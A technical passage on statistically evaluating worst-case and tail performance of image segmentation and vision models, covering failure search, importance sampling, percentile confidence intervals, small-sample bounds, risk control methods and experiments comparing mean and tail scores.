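Most later work has developed the automatic approach. Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a network trained on both images and text to place similar images close together, then looks for groups in which the model makes similar errors. Because the network also handles text, Domino can suggest a description of each group. In tests on 1,235 problems with a known subgroup that the model handled badly, Domino identified the subgroup in 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. More recent systems such as LADDER (Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) use a large language model to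 read captions or radiology reports and propose what the failures have in common.

A 36% success rate is useful for finding problems but far too low to show that none exist. Automatic grouping also produces false leads. Some small groups score badly by chance, as with the product reviewers in Koh and colleagues' benchmark, and a program that searches for low-scoring groups will find more of these chance results. To check a suspicious group, the tester should collect new images that fit its description and measure the failure rate on those.

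Grouping methods can only find subgroups that are in the test set, so they will miss dust storms if it contains no images of them.

### Searching for failures

A simulator can produce scenes that nobody has photographed. In a targeted search, a program varies settings such as fog density, sun angle and the distance to the car ahead, and uses the results so far to choose the next scene. DNV, a company that assesses safety-critical systems, describes one such search in its article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The search uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, and concentrates its tests near that boundary, where they are most informative.

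A search can show that failures exist and which settings cause them. It can't show how common they are, because it selects scenes that look likely to fail. If 300 of 500 searched scenes end in failure, the failure rate in ordinary use could still be far below 60%.

Importance sampling turns such a test into an estimate of the real failure rate by weighting each result. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in operation and q(x) its probability in the test. For n test scenes,

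estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of [p(x) / q(x)] × fail(x)

where fail(x) is 1 if the model fails on the scene and 0 otherwise. A scene that is 100 times as common in the test as on the road counts for a hundredth. The reweighting of strata is a simple case of this. Hazardous images made up a third of the 1,500 but 0.2% of operation, so each has a weight of 0.006, while each ordinary image has a weight of about 1.5. The formula gives 1.2%, as before.

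In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the formula to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then reweight them to match the original model's probabilities. This method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

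Testers of language models can calculate both p and q exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to every answer. Nobody can calculate the probability that a car's camera will record a particular picture, so testers of vision models have to define p over the settings of a simulator, or over a few broad strata, and estimate it from weather records and traffic data.

### How the estimate can go wrong

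Suppose dense fog occurs in one scene in 10,000, and the model fails on 60% of such scenes. The true failure rate from fog is 0.006%, so random testing would need nearly 17,000 scenes to find one failure on average. A tester who draws 500 scenes from dense fog and 500 from normal operation will see about 300 failures in fog. Each has a weight of about 0.0002, so the estimate over all 1,000 scenes is 0.006%, which matches the true rate.

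Suppose the model also fails whenever the car leaves a tunnel into low sun, which happens in one scene in 5,000, but the search never found this failure. The true failure rate is then 0.026%. If all 1,000 test scenes had come from dense fog, none could have included a tunnel exit, and the estimate would have stayed at 0.006% however many scenes the tester added. Angell and colleagues explain that the estimate is unbiased only if every outcome possible in operation is also possible in the test.

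Drawing some of the scenes from normal operation satisfies this condition, and DNV recommends such a mixture for that reason. The mixture removes the bias, so the estimates average out to the true rate over many repeated tests. But a team usually runs only one test, and its result can be misleading. The 500 normal scenes have about a 10% chance of including a tunnel exit. The other 90% of the time, the estimate is still about 0.006%, less than a quarter of the true rate. When a tunnel exit is included, it has a weight of 2 and adds 0.2 percentage points, so the estimate is about eight times the true rate.

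The estimate can't be more accurate than p, either. If dense fog is twice as common as the tester assumed, fog's contribution to the true failure rate is twice the estimate. The simulator also has to be realistic. DNV lists both requirements as assumptions behind the upper bounds its method puts on failure probability. In its two case studies, a car's adaptive cruise control and a drone holding its height, targeted sampling gave tighter bounds than random testing. Neither study tested a vision model, for which the simulator would also have to render realistic images.

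Testers can bias the final estimate by including results from the search. The choice of each scene in the search depended on earlier failures, so the simple formula no longer applies. It is safer to finish the search, fix q, and then draw new scenes from it for the estimate.

A test set made from version 1's past failures is as one-sided as the SonoBase count, because version 2 can only match or beat version 1 on it. It is good for checking that old failures don't return, but to compare the two versions, the team needs hazardous images that it chose without looking at either version's results.

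## How many images a tail measure needs

In a test set of 500 images, the worst 5% is 25 images and the worst 1% is only five. If one of those five scores changes by 0.5, the worst-1% average moves by 0.1, which is larger than many of the improvements claimed in papers.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large comparison of ways to calculate confidence intervals, found that a reliable and precise interval needed from tens to thousands of cases, depending on the task, the metric and how the scores were combined. Classification needed far more cases than segmentation because a right-or-wrong answer supplies one bit of information per patient, while an overlap score uses every pixel. A failure rate has the same limitation as classification because it reduces each overlap score to pass or fail.

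### An interval for a percentile

Suppose the 500 test images are independent random draws from the images the model will process in use. Let Q be the true 5th percentile of scores, the one a tester would find with unlimited images. Each test image has a 5% chance of scoring at or below Q, so the number that do, B, follows a binomial distribution with n = 500 and p = 0.05, which has a mean of 25. We can therefore calculate how far B is likely to be from 25 without knowing Q.

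The kth-lowest score is at or below Q if at least k images score at or below Q. The lth-lowest score is above Q if fewer than l images do. Therefore

P(kth-lowest score ≤ Q < lth-lowest score) = P(k ≤ B ≤ l − 1) = sum over s from k to l − 1 of C(n, s) pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s images out of n. For 500 images, B is 15 or less with a probability of 2.0%, and 36 or more with a probability of 2.0%. The 16th-lowest and 36th-lowest scores therefore enclose the true 5th percentile with 96% confidence. (Ranks 16 and 35 just miss, at 94.99%.)

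If those two scores are 0.31 and 0.55, and the 25th-lowest is 0.42, the tester should report a 5th percentile of 0.42 with an interval from 0.31 to 0.55. Someone who only wants to know how low the 5th percentile might be can use a one-sided bound. With 95% confidence, the true 5th percentile is at least the 17th-lowest score.

For the 1st percentile of the same 500 images, the interval runs from the lowest score to the 11th-lowest, so a single wrong label can determine its lower end.

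This method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, so it suits image scores, which tend to cluster near 1 with a few near 0. Engineers also use it for other systems. In an example from *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, the 85th and 97th of 100 outputs, counting from the lowest, enclose the 90th percentile with 95.2% confidence. By symmetry, the 4th-lowest and 16th-lowest of 100 image scores enclose the 10th percentile with the same confidence. The paper also sensibly proposes accepting a system only if the whole interval, not just the estimate, lies within the safe limits.

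The confidence interval remains valid when scores are tied. The documentation for *eqnpar*, a function in the R package EnvStats, gives formulas for discrete data, which imply that the true percentile lies between the two scores, or equals one of them, with at least the stated confidence. The same ranks therefore work for a segmentation model with many scores of exactly 0.

### Tests without a failure

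The same reasoning shows how small a test can be. If a model's true failure rate is q, the chance that n independent images all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the rate is below q, a test without failures needs enough images that

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q)

For q = 5% and δ = 5%, that takes 59 images, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. With the same δ, it takes 299 images for q = 1% and 2,995 for q = 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by q.

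*Beyond Point Estimates* (Lehmann and Paromau, 2025) gives the same numbers, 59 and 299, as the smallest sample sizes that allow a two-sided 95% interval for the 5th and 1st percentiles, respectively. Its samples are repeated training runs rather than images, but the mathematics is identical. With 59 images, the interval for the 5th percentile runs from the lowest score to the highest, so it is valid but useless.

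A test can also allow a few failures if it is larger:

| Failures allowed | Images to show a rate below 5% | Images to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These are the smallest tests that could show a model meets the limit, and a good model can easily fail them. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% satisfies a 1% limit, but has only a 22% chance of classifying 299 images without a failure. It would need a true rate of about 0.035% to pass nine times out of ten. A team that expects its model to be only slightly better than the limit needs a much larger test.

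The tester must also choose a row of the table before testing. Suppose a team tests 59 images, sees one failure and decides to continue to 93, where one failure is allowed. A model that fails on 5% of images now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

These numbers apply to each stratum separately. If only 30 images show a vehicle ahead in fog, and the model handles all of them correctly, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in such scenes is below 9.5%. With ten strata, a tester who wants to be 95% confident about all ten at once can require 99.5% confidence for each. That raises the minimum per stratum from 59 images to 104, or 1,040 altogether.

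### Seven failures in 1,051 slices

Basu's spleen test found a failure rate of 0.67% on 1,051 slices, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.27% to 1.38%. The upper bound is about five times the lower, so even the basic failure rate is uncertain with this many slices.

Basu then altered the slices in ten ways and found no statistically significant increase in failures. Basu used McNemar's test, which considers only slices whose result changed and measures whether new failures outnumber repaired ones by more than chance would explain. If an alteration repaired none of the seven original failures, the exact version of the test would require six new ones to reach the usual 5% level. Basu's correction for making ten comparisons raised that requirement to nine, so failures would have had to rise from seven to sixteen for a single alteration to count as significant.

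If an alteration doubled the failure rate, it would add seven failures on average. It would add nine or more only about 27% of the time, so the study would probably have missed it. Detecting a doubling four times out of five would take roughly 1,700 independent slices, and more if the alteration also fixed some failures.

In Basu's test, nine of the ten alterations had between four and six failures, and the other had eight, so large increases are unlikely. But a hospital couldn't use this test to find out whether a new scanner could raise the failure rate from 0.67% to 1%.

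### Images from the same patient or video

The 1,051 slices also came from only 41 scans. If the model fails on one slice of a spleen, it is more likely to fail on the next, so the slices aren't independent and the interval of 0.27% to 1.38% is probably too narrow.

A standard formula estimates how many independent images a clustered sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. With about 26 slices per scan, a correlation of only 0.1 makes 1,051 slices as informative as about 300 independent ones. A correlation of 1 would make them only as informative as 41.

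Clustering also means that the number of failures can differ from the number of patients affected. Basu's seven failures affected 17% of the patients if each came from a different patient, but 2.4% if they all came from one. For a claim about patients, the minimum of 59 therefore means 59 patients without a failure, however many slices each one contributes.

Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, show how much precision can be lost when many images come from the same people. They tested models that outline a lesion with the help of a written caption, using 2,113 chest X-rays from 474 people. In one check, a simple rule for naming the affected parts of the lungs agreed with the annotators on 51.5% of the X-rays. Their 95% interval, calculated by resampling people, is 47.3% to 55.6%. Treating every X-ray as independent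 would give 49.4% to 53.6%, about half the width. The 2,113 X-rays therefore estimated the agreement rate about as precisely as 560 independent ones would.

Duplicates cause a similar problem. Nataraj and colleagues found that 55 of the 60 images in one colonoscopy test set also appear in another, so anyone who pools the two sets counts those 55 twice. They repeated their analyses without the duplicates.

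For video, each recording is a cluster, and a thousand consecutive frames may show the same pedestrian. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* proves that dependence shrinks the effective sample for tail averages only from n to about n / log n, ignoring constants, if the dependence fades quickly as observations get further apart. Video may not meet that condition, because frames of a stationary lorry may stay alike for as long as the lorry is in view.

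### Comparing two models on the same images

Most evaluations compare a new version of a model with an old one. Checking whether the intervals for the two models' 5th percentiles overlap is a poor test, because it ignores that both models processed the same images. The rank method can't be applied directly to the difference between the two percentiles either, because, as *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles* (2022) explains, the link between percentiles and ranked values doesn't carry over to differences.

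The usual solution is the paired bootstrap, which imitates the effect of drawing a new test set:

1. Record both models' scores for every image.
2. Draw n images at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep each image's two scores together.
3. Calculate the tail measure for each model on the drawn images, and subtract.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

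If the images are clustered, step 2 draws whole patients or videos and keeps all their images. Nataraj and colleagues did this for 681 colonoscopy images, which they grouped into 273 clusters by video.

Pairing, or testing both conditions on the same images, can reveal small differences. When Nataraj's group rewrote the captions in a terser style, the average Dice score over 2,872 images fell by 0.58 points out of 100, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.70. If Dice scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, testing the two styles on separate sets of that size would have given an interval of about plus or minus one point, too wide to distinguish a 0.58-point drop from zero.

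How much pairing helps in the tail depends on whether the two models fail on the same images. Suppose an old model fails on 25 of 500 images and a new one on 15. If the new model's 15 failures are all among the old model's 25, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.002, which is strong evidence of improvement. If the models have no failures in common, the p-value is 0.15. The failure rates are 5% and 3% in both cases, so readers can't judge the strength of the evidence from the rates alone.

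The bootstrap becomes unreliable at very low percentiles. It only reuses scores from the test set, so it never produces a score worse than the worst one there, and about 37% of resamples leave out the worst image. Lehmann and Paromau warn against the ordinary bootstrap for percentiles other than the median, and use a version that extrapolates beyond the lowest and highest values. With image scores, the extrapolated values can fall below 0 and have to be cut off there.

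The paired bootstrap is a reasonable approximation for the worst 5% of 500 images, which is 25 images. The worst 1% is only five images, and no resampling method can make up for having so few. In that case, the tester should collect more images or choose a larger q.

### The uncertainty of a tail average

A tail average over 25 images is less precise than an ordinary average of 25 scores, because chance also determines which images are in the tail. For large samples of independent images, its standard error is approximately

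√( [V + (1 − a)(Q − T)²] / (n × a) )

where a is the tail's share of the images, Q is the percentile at its upper edge, and V and T are the variance and mean of the scores in the tail. Suppose the worst 5% of 500 images have scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. Then T is 0.25, V is 0.021 and the standard error is 0.057, about twice what the 25 scores alone would suggest. The 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.36. To narrow it to 0.05 either side, the tester would need about 2,500 images.

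This formula is an approximation that fails when the tail contains only a few images. A regulator may prefer a bound that holds for any sample size.

### Quantile Risk Control

Snell and colleagues developed Quantile Risk Control to provide such bounds. It works with losses (1 minus the score) and has four steps:

1. Sort the n losses from lowest to highest.
2. For each rank i, calculate a number bᵢ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of images with losses no higher than the ith one is at least bᵢ for every rank at once.
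3. Draw a staircase through these numbers. With the chosen confidence, the true cumulative curve lies on or above it everywhere.
4. Calculate the tail measure from the staircase instead of the observed losses. The result is an upper bound on the true value.

Step 2 is possible because the true shares have the same distribution for every model with continuously distributed losses. The share of images at or below the ith-lowest loss is distributed like the ith-lowest of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The numbers bᵢ therefore depend only on n, δ and the chosen statistical test, and can be calculated before the model is run. Ties between losses only make the bound more conservative.

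Step 4 works for any measure that weights images by rank, including percentiles and tail averages. The same staircase bounds all these measures, so an auditor can ask for another of them afterwards and the guarantee still holds.

The choice of test in step 2 matters a great deal. A classic method allows the same error everywhere on the curve, equal to √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). For 500 images and 95% confidence, that error is 5.5 percentage points, which is wider than the worst 5% itself, so the method gives no useful bound on the average loss there. Snell and colleagues instead adapt the Berk-Jones test, which allows smaller errors near the ends of the curve. Their version ignores the low-loss ranks that don't affect the tail.

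They tried this on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with a network that lists which of 80 kinds of object are present. They used 500 images to choose among 500 settings for how confident the network must be before it lists an object. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time checking the chosen setting on 1,500 other images. The loss gives equal weight to missed objects and wrongly listed ones.

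| Measure | Tightest 95% bound | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| 90th percentile of loss | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Average loss over the worst 10% | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The bound on the mean is close to the actual mean, but the bound on the tail average is twice the actual tail average. The tail average didn't exceed its bound in any of the 1,000 trials, although the method allows this in 5% of them, so the bound was far looser than necessary.

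Much of this caution comes from allowing for images worse than any in the sample. After testing 500 images, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than 0.6% of images in use have a higher loss than the worst one seen. Those images might have a loss of 1, so the bound must be calculated as if they do. They could make up 12% of the worst 5% of images, but 60% of the worst 1%.

Choosing among 500 settings makes this worse, because the researchers divided the permitted 5% error equally among the settings. Each setting then needs 99.99% confidence, and the share of possible unseen images rises from 0.6% to at least 1.8%. A tester with one finished model doesn't need to divide the error.

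### The occupancy-based method

In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) get tighter bounds by covering only one tail measure on a future batch of known size, rather than enclosing the whole cumulative curve.

Suppose there are n labelled calibration images and a future batch of m images. The n calibration losses divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 bins, and each future loss falls into one of them. If the two sets come from the same distribution and there are no ties, every possible combination of bin counts for the future losses is equally likely. With two calibration images and two future ones, there are six combinations, so the chance that both future losses exceed both calibration losses is one in six.

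For each way of filling the bins, the method raises every future loss to the top of its bin and calculates the tail measure. For 90% confidence, the bound is the value that 90% of these results don't exceed. Realistic sample sizes give far too many arrangements to list, so a computer draws a random selection of them.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on 798 colonoscopy images with PraNet, a network that outlines polyps. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the network missed. In each of 1,000 trials, they used 200 images to decide how readily the network should mark a pixel as polyp, and 500 to check the result. They wanted the average loss over the worst 20% of images to be at most 0.4, with 90% confidence.

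| Method | Trials that met the target | Average gap to the target | Average size of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranked losses | 100% | 0.366 | 47.0 |
| Truncated Berk-Jones | 100% | 0.324 | 41.9 |
| Large-sample approximation | 84.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Occupancy-based | 93.5% | 0.120 | 20.1 |

The first two rows are versions of Quantile Risk Control. Both met the target every time, but were far more cautious than it required. An average gap of 0.324 means that the network missed only about 8% of the polyp's pixels in the worst fifth of images, when the target allowed 40%. It did this by marking about twice the area it marked under the occupancy-based method. Because the loss ignores false alarms, the extra area didn't increase it, but a doctor would have to look at that area.

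The large-sample approximation, from 2025, is valid only as the number of calibration images approaches infinity. With 200 images, about 40 of them in the tail, it met the target in 84.4% of trials instead of the intended 90%. Other approximate intervals for tail measures may also fall short when the tail contains so few images.

The new method's guarantee covers a batch of 500 images, although the researchers also describe the limit in which the batch becomes infinitely large. Using the method to choose a setting also requires a loss that never rises as the network marks more pixels. A loss based on missed pixels meets this requirement, but one based on IoU or Dice doesn't, because those scores fall when the network marks too much. For those scores, the method can still bound a tail measure for one fixed model, but the proof doesn't cover using it to pick the best setting.

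### When the images in use are different

Every interval and bound in this section assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the images the model sees in use. More test images tighten the bound, but they don't make this assumption more likely to be true. For example, a thousand clear-weather images can give a precise estimate of the failure rate in clear weather, but the rate may be different in other weather.

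A 2026 study of street scenes, *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, examined what happens when the images change. The researchers recorded video from bicycles in Lisbon and trained three networks to label each pixel as path, object or background. They rejected any pixel where the network's uncertainty exceeded a limit set for that label. They chose the limits on calibration images to keep the error rate among accepted pixels below a target.

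They then ran the procedure on COCO, with people, cars and buses as the objects. At a target error rate of 1%, between 7% and 9% of the pixels accepted as "person" were wrong, even though the networks had rejected at least 70% of the pixels. The study concludes that changing the dataset weakens this kind of error control. The object classes changed along with the pictures, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of new scenery.

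In the Lisbon tests, one of the networks, SegFormer, had an error rate of at least 35% on the pixels it accepted as path, even though the targets were between 1% and 10% and the test images came from the same city. This may be partly because the researchers calibrated on individual pixels. Millions of pixels from a few bicycle rides are heavily clustered, so they may contain much less information than the same number of independent pixels.

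If only the mix of conditions changes, and the change stays within the 20-fold reweighting described earlier, a lower bound on the worst-5% average still limits how far the mean score can fall. The bound doesn't cover conditions that the test left out, such as a dust storm or a new scanner.

The Lisbon researchers recommend continuous monitoring and recalibration when conditions change. Both require labelled images from the new conditions, and the earlier minimum still applies. After a camera is replaced, it takes at least 59 independent images without a failure to show that the failure rate is still below 5%.

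## What experiments show about typical and worst-case performance

When researchers compare several networks on one dataset, the network with the best average usually also has one of the best tails. Typical and tail results diverge more often when someone updates an existing model or sets its decision threshold by an average error rate. Nobody has a good estimate of how often they diverge, because few papers report both a median and a low percentile. Most of the studies below report means or pooled scores, so they are better evidence about averages than about medians.

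### Medians beside low scores

*HippoMamba* (2026) describes a network that outlines the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, on MRI scans. Its example images show the cases closest to three percentiles of 260 Dice scores: 0.93 at the 90th percentile, 0.89 at the median and 0.84 at the 10th. The median is a good guide to the lower scores here, at least down to the 10th percentile. Every scan contains a hippocampus, so the network has little chance to miss one entirely or to invent one.

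Tumours vary much more. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) gives means and medians for a network that outlined three regions of brain tumours in 1,351 cases. One of these regions, the enhancing tumour, is the part that shows up brightly after an injection of contrast agent.

| Region | Mean Dice | Median Dice | Mean HD95 | Median HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.925 | 0.958 | 6.45 mm | 1.73 mm |
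| Tumour core | 0.909 | 0.964 | 6.29 mm | 1.17 mm |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.869 | 0.936 | 10.73 mm | 1.00 mm |

By median HD95, the network outlines the enhancing tumour best of the three regions. By mean HD95, it outlines it worst.

Much of that reversal comes from 33 patients who had no enhancing tumour. The network marked a small one in some of them. Excluding all 33 lowers the mean HD95 from 10.73 to 5.62 mm but leaves the median at 1.00 mm, so the median does not reflect these errors. For the mean to fall that much, the 33 cases must average about 215 mm, which is longer than a brain. The scoring software presumably assigns a large fixed penalty when there is no true outline to measure from, which would make the mean exaggerate the errors.

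In other studies, the model with the better typical score also fails less often and less severely. *Do Diabetic Foot Ulcer Segmentation Models Generalize?* (2026) tested three networks on photographs from collections they had not trained on, and counted a Dice score below 0.4 as a failure. On one collection, DFUC2022, a transformer network called SegFormer-B2 scored higher than two convolutional networks across most of the range and failed less often. Its failures clustered just below 0.4, whereas more of the convolutional networks' failures were close to zero. None of the three segmented the hardest photographs well. These tended to be dark or to show small or partly hidden wounds.

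In the contest to outline surgical instruments, by contrast, the team that won on accuracy came only fourth by 5th percentile. These examples are too few to show how often medians are misleading. One plausible explanation for the different results is that a median is a better guide to worst-case performance when the object is always present and similar in size than when it may be tiny or absent.

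### Fifteen networks on twelve datasets

The broadest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained each of their 15 networks three times and ranked them by results on ten of the 12 datasets. They report pooled scores, means and tail averages, but no medians. The rankings by mean and by tail average were mostly alike, except that one UNet dropped in rank on the worst 5% of images.

Their Cityscapes figures show how close the agreement was. The table gives IoU in percent for five of the networks, averaged over images and then over classes. Each network's name gives its design and the component that extracts features from the image.

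| Network | Mean | Worst-5% average | Mean on night images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt | 71.2 | 19.5 | 49.6 |
| SegFormer, MiT-B4 | 70.7 | 20.0 | 50.1 |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet101 | 70.2 | 17.1 | 33.2 |
| DeepLabV3+, MobileViTV2 | 68.5 | 17.8 | 31.9 |
| DeepLabV3+, MobileNetV2 | 66.8 | 15.4 | 15.0 |

A developer who chose by the mean would pick UPerNet with ConvNeXt and lose only half a point on the worst 5%. The order changes more further down the ranking. DeepLabV3+ with ResNet101 leads the MobileViTV2 version by 1.7 points on the mean but trails it by 0.7 on the tail average. Both gaps are larger than the variation between training runs, but neither is large enough to make one network clearly safer.

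The last column is more worrying. Wang's group trained the networks on Cityscapes, which shows streets by day, then tested them on 50 photographs of streets at night. The scores of all 15 networks were within 4.4 points of each other by day but spread over 35 points at night.

The daytime worst-5% average predicted the night results no better than the daytime mean did. Among the 14 networks other than UNet, the rank correlation with the night results (1 would mean an identical order) is 0.85 for the daytime mean and 0.79 for the daytime worst-5% average. The lowest-scoring daytime images are hard for reasons other than darkness, such as small objects, so they can't replace a separate test at night.

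On PASCAL Context, every network scored zero over the worst 1% of images, even though one network's average score was 14 points higher than another's. A class appears in about 490 of the dataset's 5,104 test images on average, so its worst 1% is only four or five images.

### Changing the loss function

Developers also try to improve a network by changing its loss function, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. This gives another way to test whether average scores track the worst ones. The usual loss, cross-entropy, penalises each pixel separately, so large objects dominate it. Wang and colleagues combined it with a second term that rewards overlap, and tried several ways of averaging that overlap. They used DeepLabV3+ with ResNet101, and the scores are again IoU in percent.

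| Overlap term in the loss | Cityscapes: pooled | Cityscapes: per image | Cityscapes: per class | ADE20K: pooled | ADE20K: per image | ADE20K: per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 74.6 | 67.6 | 45.0 | 53.7 | 39.7 |
| Pooled | 81.2 | 75.3 | 69.0 | 47.2 | 57.7 | 46.7 |
| Per image | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 45.8 | 58.4 | 45.6 |
| Per class | 80.8 | 76.2 | 70.5 | 46.6 | 58.7 | 47.0 |

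On Cityscapes, adding the per-class term raised the per-class score by 2.9 points but raised the pooled score by only 0.1, which is within the variation between runs. A developer looking only at the pooled score would have concluded that the new loss made no difference. The per-image term raised the per-image mean by 1.7 points but slightly lowered the pooled score.

The table compares averages with other averages. It shows that a pooled score can miss a real improvement on individual images, but it doesn't show whether those images were easy or hard.

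*RankSEG-RMA* also reports results on the worst-scoring images. Its algorithm keeps the trained network unchanged and replaces only the last step, which turns each pixel's probabilities into a label. It chooses the set of pixels with the highest expected Dice score for the whole image, whereas the usual rule gives each pixel its most probable label.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 of being tumour, independently of each other. The usual rule marks only the first pixel. Its expected Dice score is 1 × 0.42 + 2/3 × 0.28 = 0.61, because there is a 42% chance that only the first pixel is tumour and a 28% chance that both are. Marking both pixels gives 1 × 0.28 + 2/3 × 0.54 = 0.64, where 54% is the chance that exactly one is tumour. The algorithm therefore marks both, although the second pixel is probably healthy.

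The next table shows the effect on mean per-image IoU and on the worst-5% average, in percentage points. LiTS and KiTS contain CT scans of liver and kidney tumours, and the other three datasets contain photographs.

| Dataset | Gain in mean | Worst 5% before | Worst 5% after | Gain in worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 0.4 | 44.8 | 46.2 | 1.4 |
| Cityscapes | 0.5 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 0.9 |
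| ADE20K | 0.7 | 25.0 | 25.6 | 0.6 |
| LiTS | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| KiTS | about 2 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 1.8 |

Both the mean and the tail rose on all five datasets, which is good evidence that improving one needn't harm the other. The tail gained more than the mean on two datasets and less on three. In PASCAL VOC, chairs, one of the worst classes, gained 2.5 points, while birds, which the network already handled well, lost 0.3.

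The gains are small, though, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the tail. On LiTS, an average IoU of 2.7% over the worst images still means the network missed nearly all of each tumour, so a doctor would be no better off. Marking doubtful pixels can also add false alarms, which a hospital would have to count separately. According to the paper, pooled scores may fall because the algorithm is designed to improve per-image scores.

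### A driving model that improved on average

Updating a model can improve its answers to some questions and worsen its answers to others. Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026), in *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this with the vision-language model Gemma-4-12B. The model answered 5,519 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes, each filmed by eight cameras. Further training raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 75.4%, a net gain of 91 correct answers. The updated model corrected 215 wrong answers but missed 124 questions it had previously answered correctly.

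Accuracy is a mean, and the median score was 1 both before and after. The informative comparison is between categories of question:

| Category | Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine perception and prediction | 691 | 459 | 500 | +41 |
| Safety-critical prediction | 659 | 542 | 530 | −12 |
| Safety-critical planning | 607 | 448 | 465 | +17 |
| Safety-critical scene understanding | 281 | 206 | 211 | +5 |
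| Safety-critical perception | 253 | 165 | 167 | +2 |
| Safety-critical captions | 158 | 91 | 96 | +5 |
| The other seven categories | 2,870 | 2,161 | 2,194 | +33 |

Rickesh and colleagues emphasise the first two rows. Routine perception accounted for almost half of the net gain, while the model got worse at predicting hazards, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy would have missed this.

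The rest of the table weakens their conclusion that training traded safety for routine accuracy. The other four safety-critical categories all improved, and the five together gained 17 correct answers. The loss of 12 correct answers in hazard prediction may also be due to chance. Over the whole test, about 6% of answers switched between right and wrong. At that rate, about 40 of the 659 hazard-prediction questions would have switched, and a net change of 12 or more in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. With 13 categories, one such result is unsurprising. The evidence for a real decline is even weaker because the questions come from only 54 scenes and so are not independent.

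The proposed explanation is reasonable. During training, the model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one, whether the question was about a parked van or a child near the kerb. It also gave eight answers to each question and learned only from differences in their rewards, so it learned nothing when all eight were right or all eight were wrong. By the end of the recorded training, rewards were identical within every logged group of eight. Hard questions that the model always got wrong would then have stopped contributing to its training.

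The authors propose larger rewards for questions about hazards. They didn't test this, so the experiment can't show whether the equal rewards caused the drop. The experiment supports publishing results by category more than it supports any particular theory of why they differ.

### Limiting the damage from an update

If an update improves some outputs and damages others, a developer could try to keep only the improvements. Yin (2026), in *RALC*, applies this idea to networks that label street scenes. Training such a network further on rain, snow and darkness makes it better in bad conditions, but can introduce errors on ordinary daytime images. RALC (Risk-Controlled Adoption of Label Changes) runs both versions on each image and decides which of the new version's changes to accept. It works as follows:

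1. Find the pixels to which the two versions give different labels. Rank them by how much more confident the new version is in its label than the old version was in its own.
2. Form a series of nested sets of changes, from all of them down to none.
3. On a few labelled daytime images, count how many errors each set adds after subtracting the errors it corrects. If the total falls, record zero.
4. On a new image, accept the largest set that passes the check below.

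The check is

(added errors recorded on the calibration images) + (pixels changed in the new image) ≤ (n + 1) × budget

where n is the number of calibration images. Nobody knows how many of the changes in the new image are errors, but each changed pixel can add at most one, so the number of changes is a safe upper limit. Removing changes from a set can remove corrections and so increase the errors, which complicates step 3. Yin therefore records, for each set, the highest loss among that set and all the smaller ones.

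Yin used a budget of about 9,694 pixels per image, roughly 1% of the picture. With ten calibration images, the limit (the right-hand side) is about 106,600. If a set of changes added 60,000 errors on those ten images, RALC can accept that set on a new image if it changes at most about 46,600 pixels there. A rule that accepts or rejects the whole update can accept it only if all the changed pixels fit within the limit, so with few calibration images it often rejects updates that would have helped.

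On 500 dashcam images taken in bad weather or at night, the old version of one network, SegFormer-B2, had a mean IoU of 32.6%. The whole-image rule raised this to 33.8%, RALC raised it to 37.0%, and accepting every change raised it to 41.4%. These scores are pooled and averaged over classes. With 250 calibration images, the whole-image rule and RALC both accepted every change, so RALC is mainly useful when labelled images are scarce.

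RALC limits the expected number of added errors, so individual images can still exceed the budget. On one daytime image, the changes it accepted added 42,324 net errors, more than four times the budget. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so the expected number of added errors can exceed the budget for a particular set. In a test with half the budget and 250 calibration images, another network used 85% of its budget on average but exceeded it in 24% of 200 random splits of the data.

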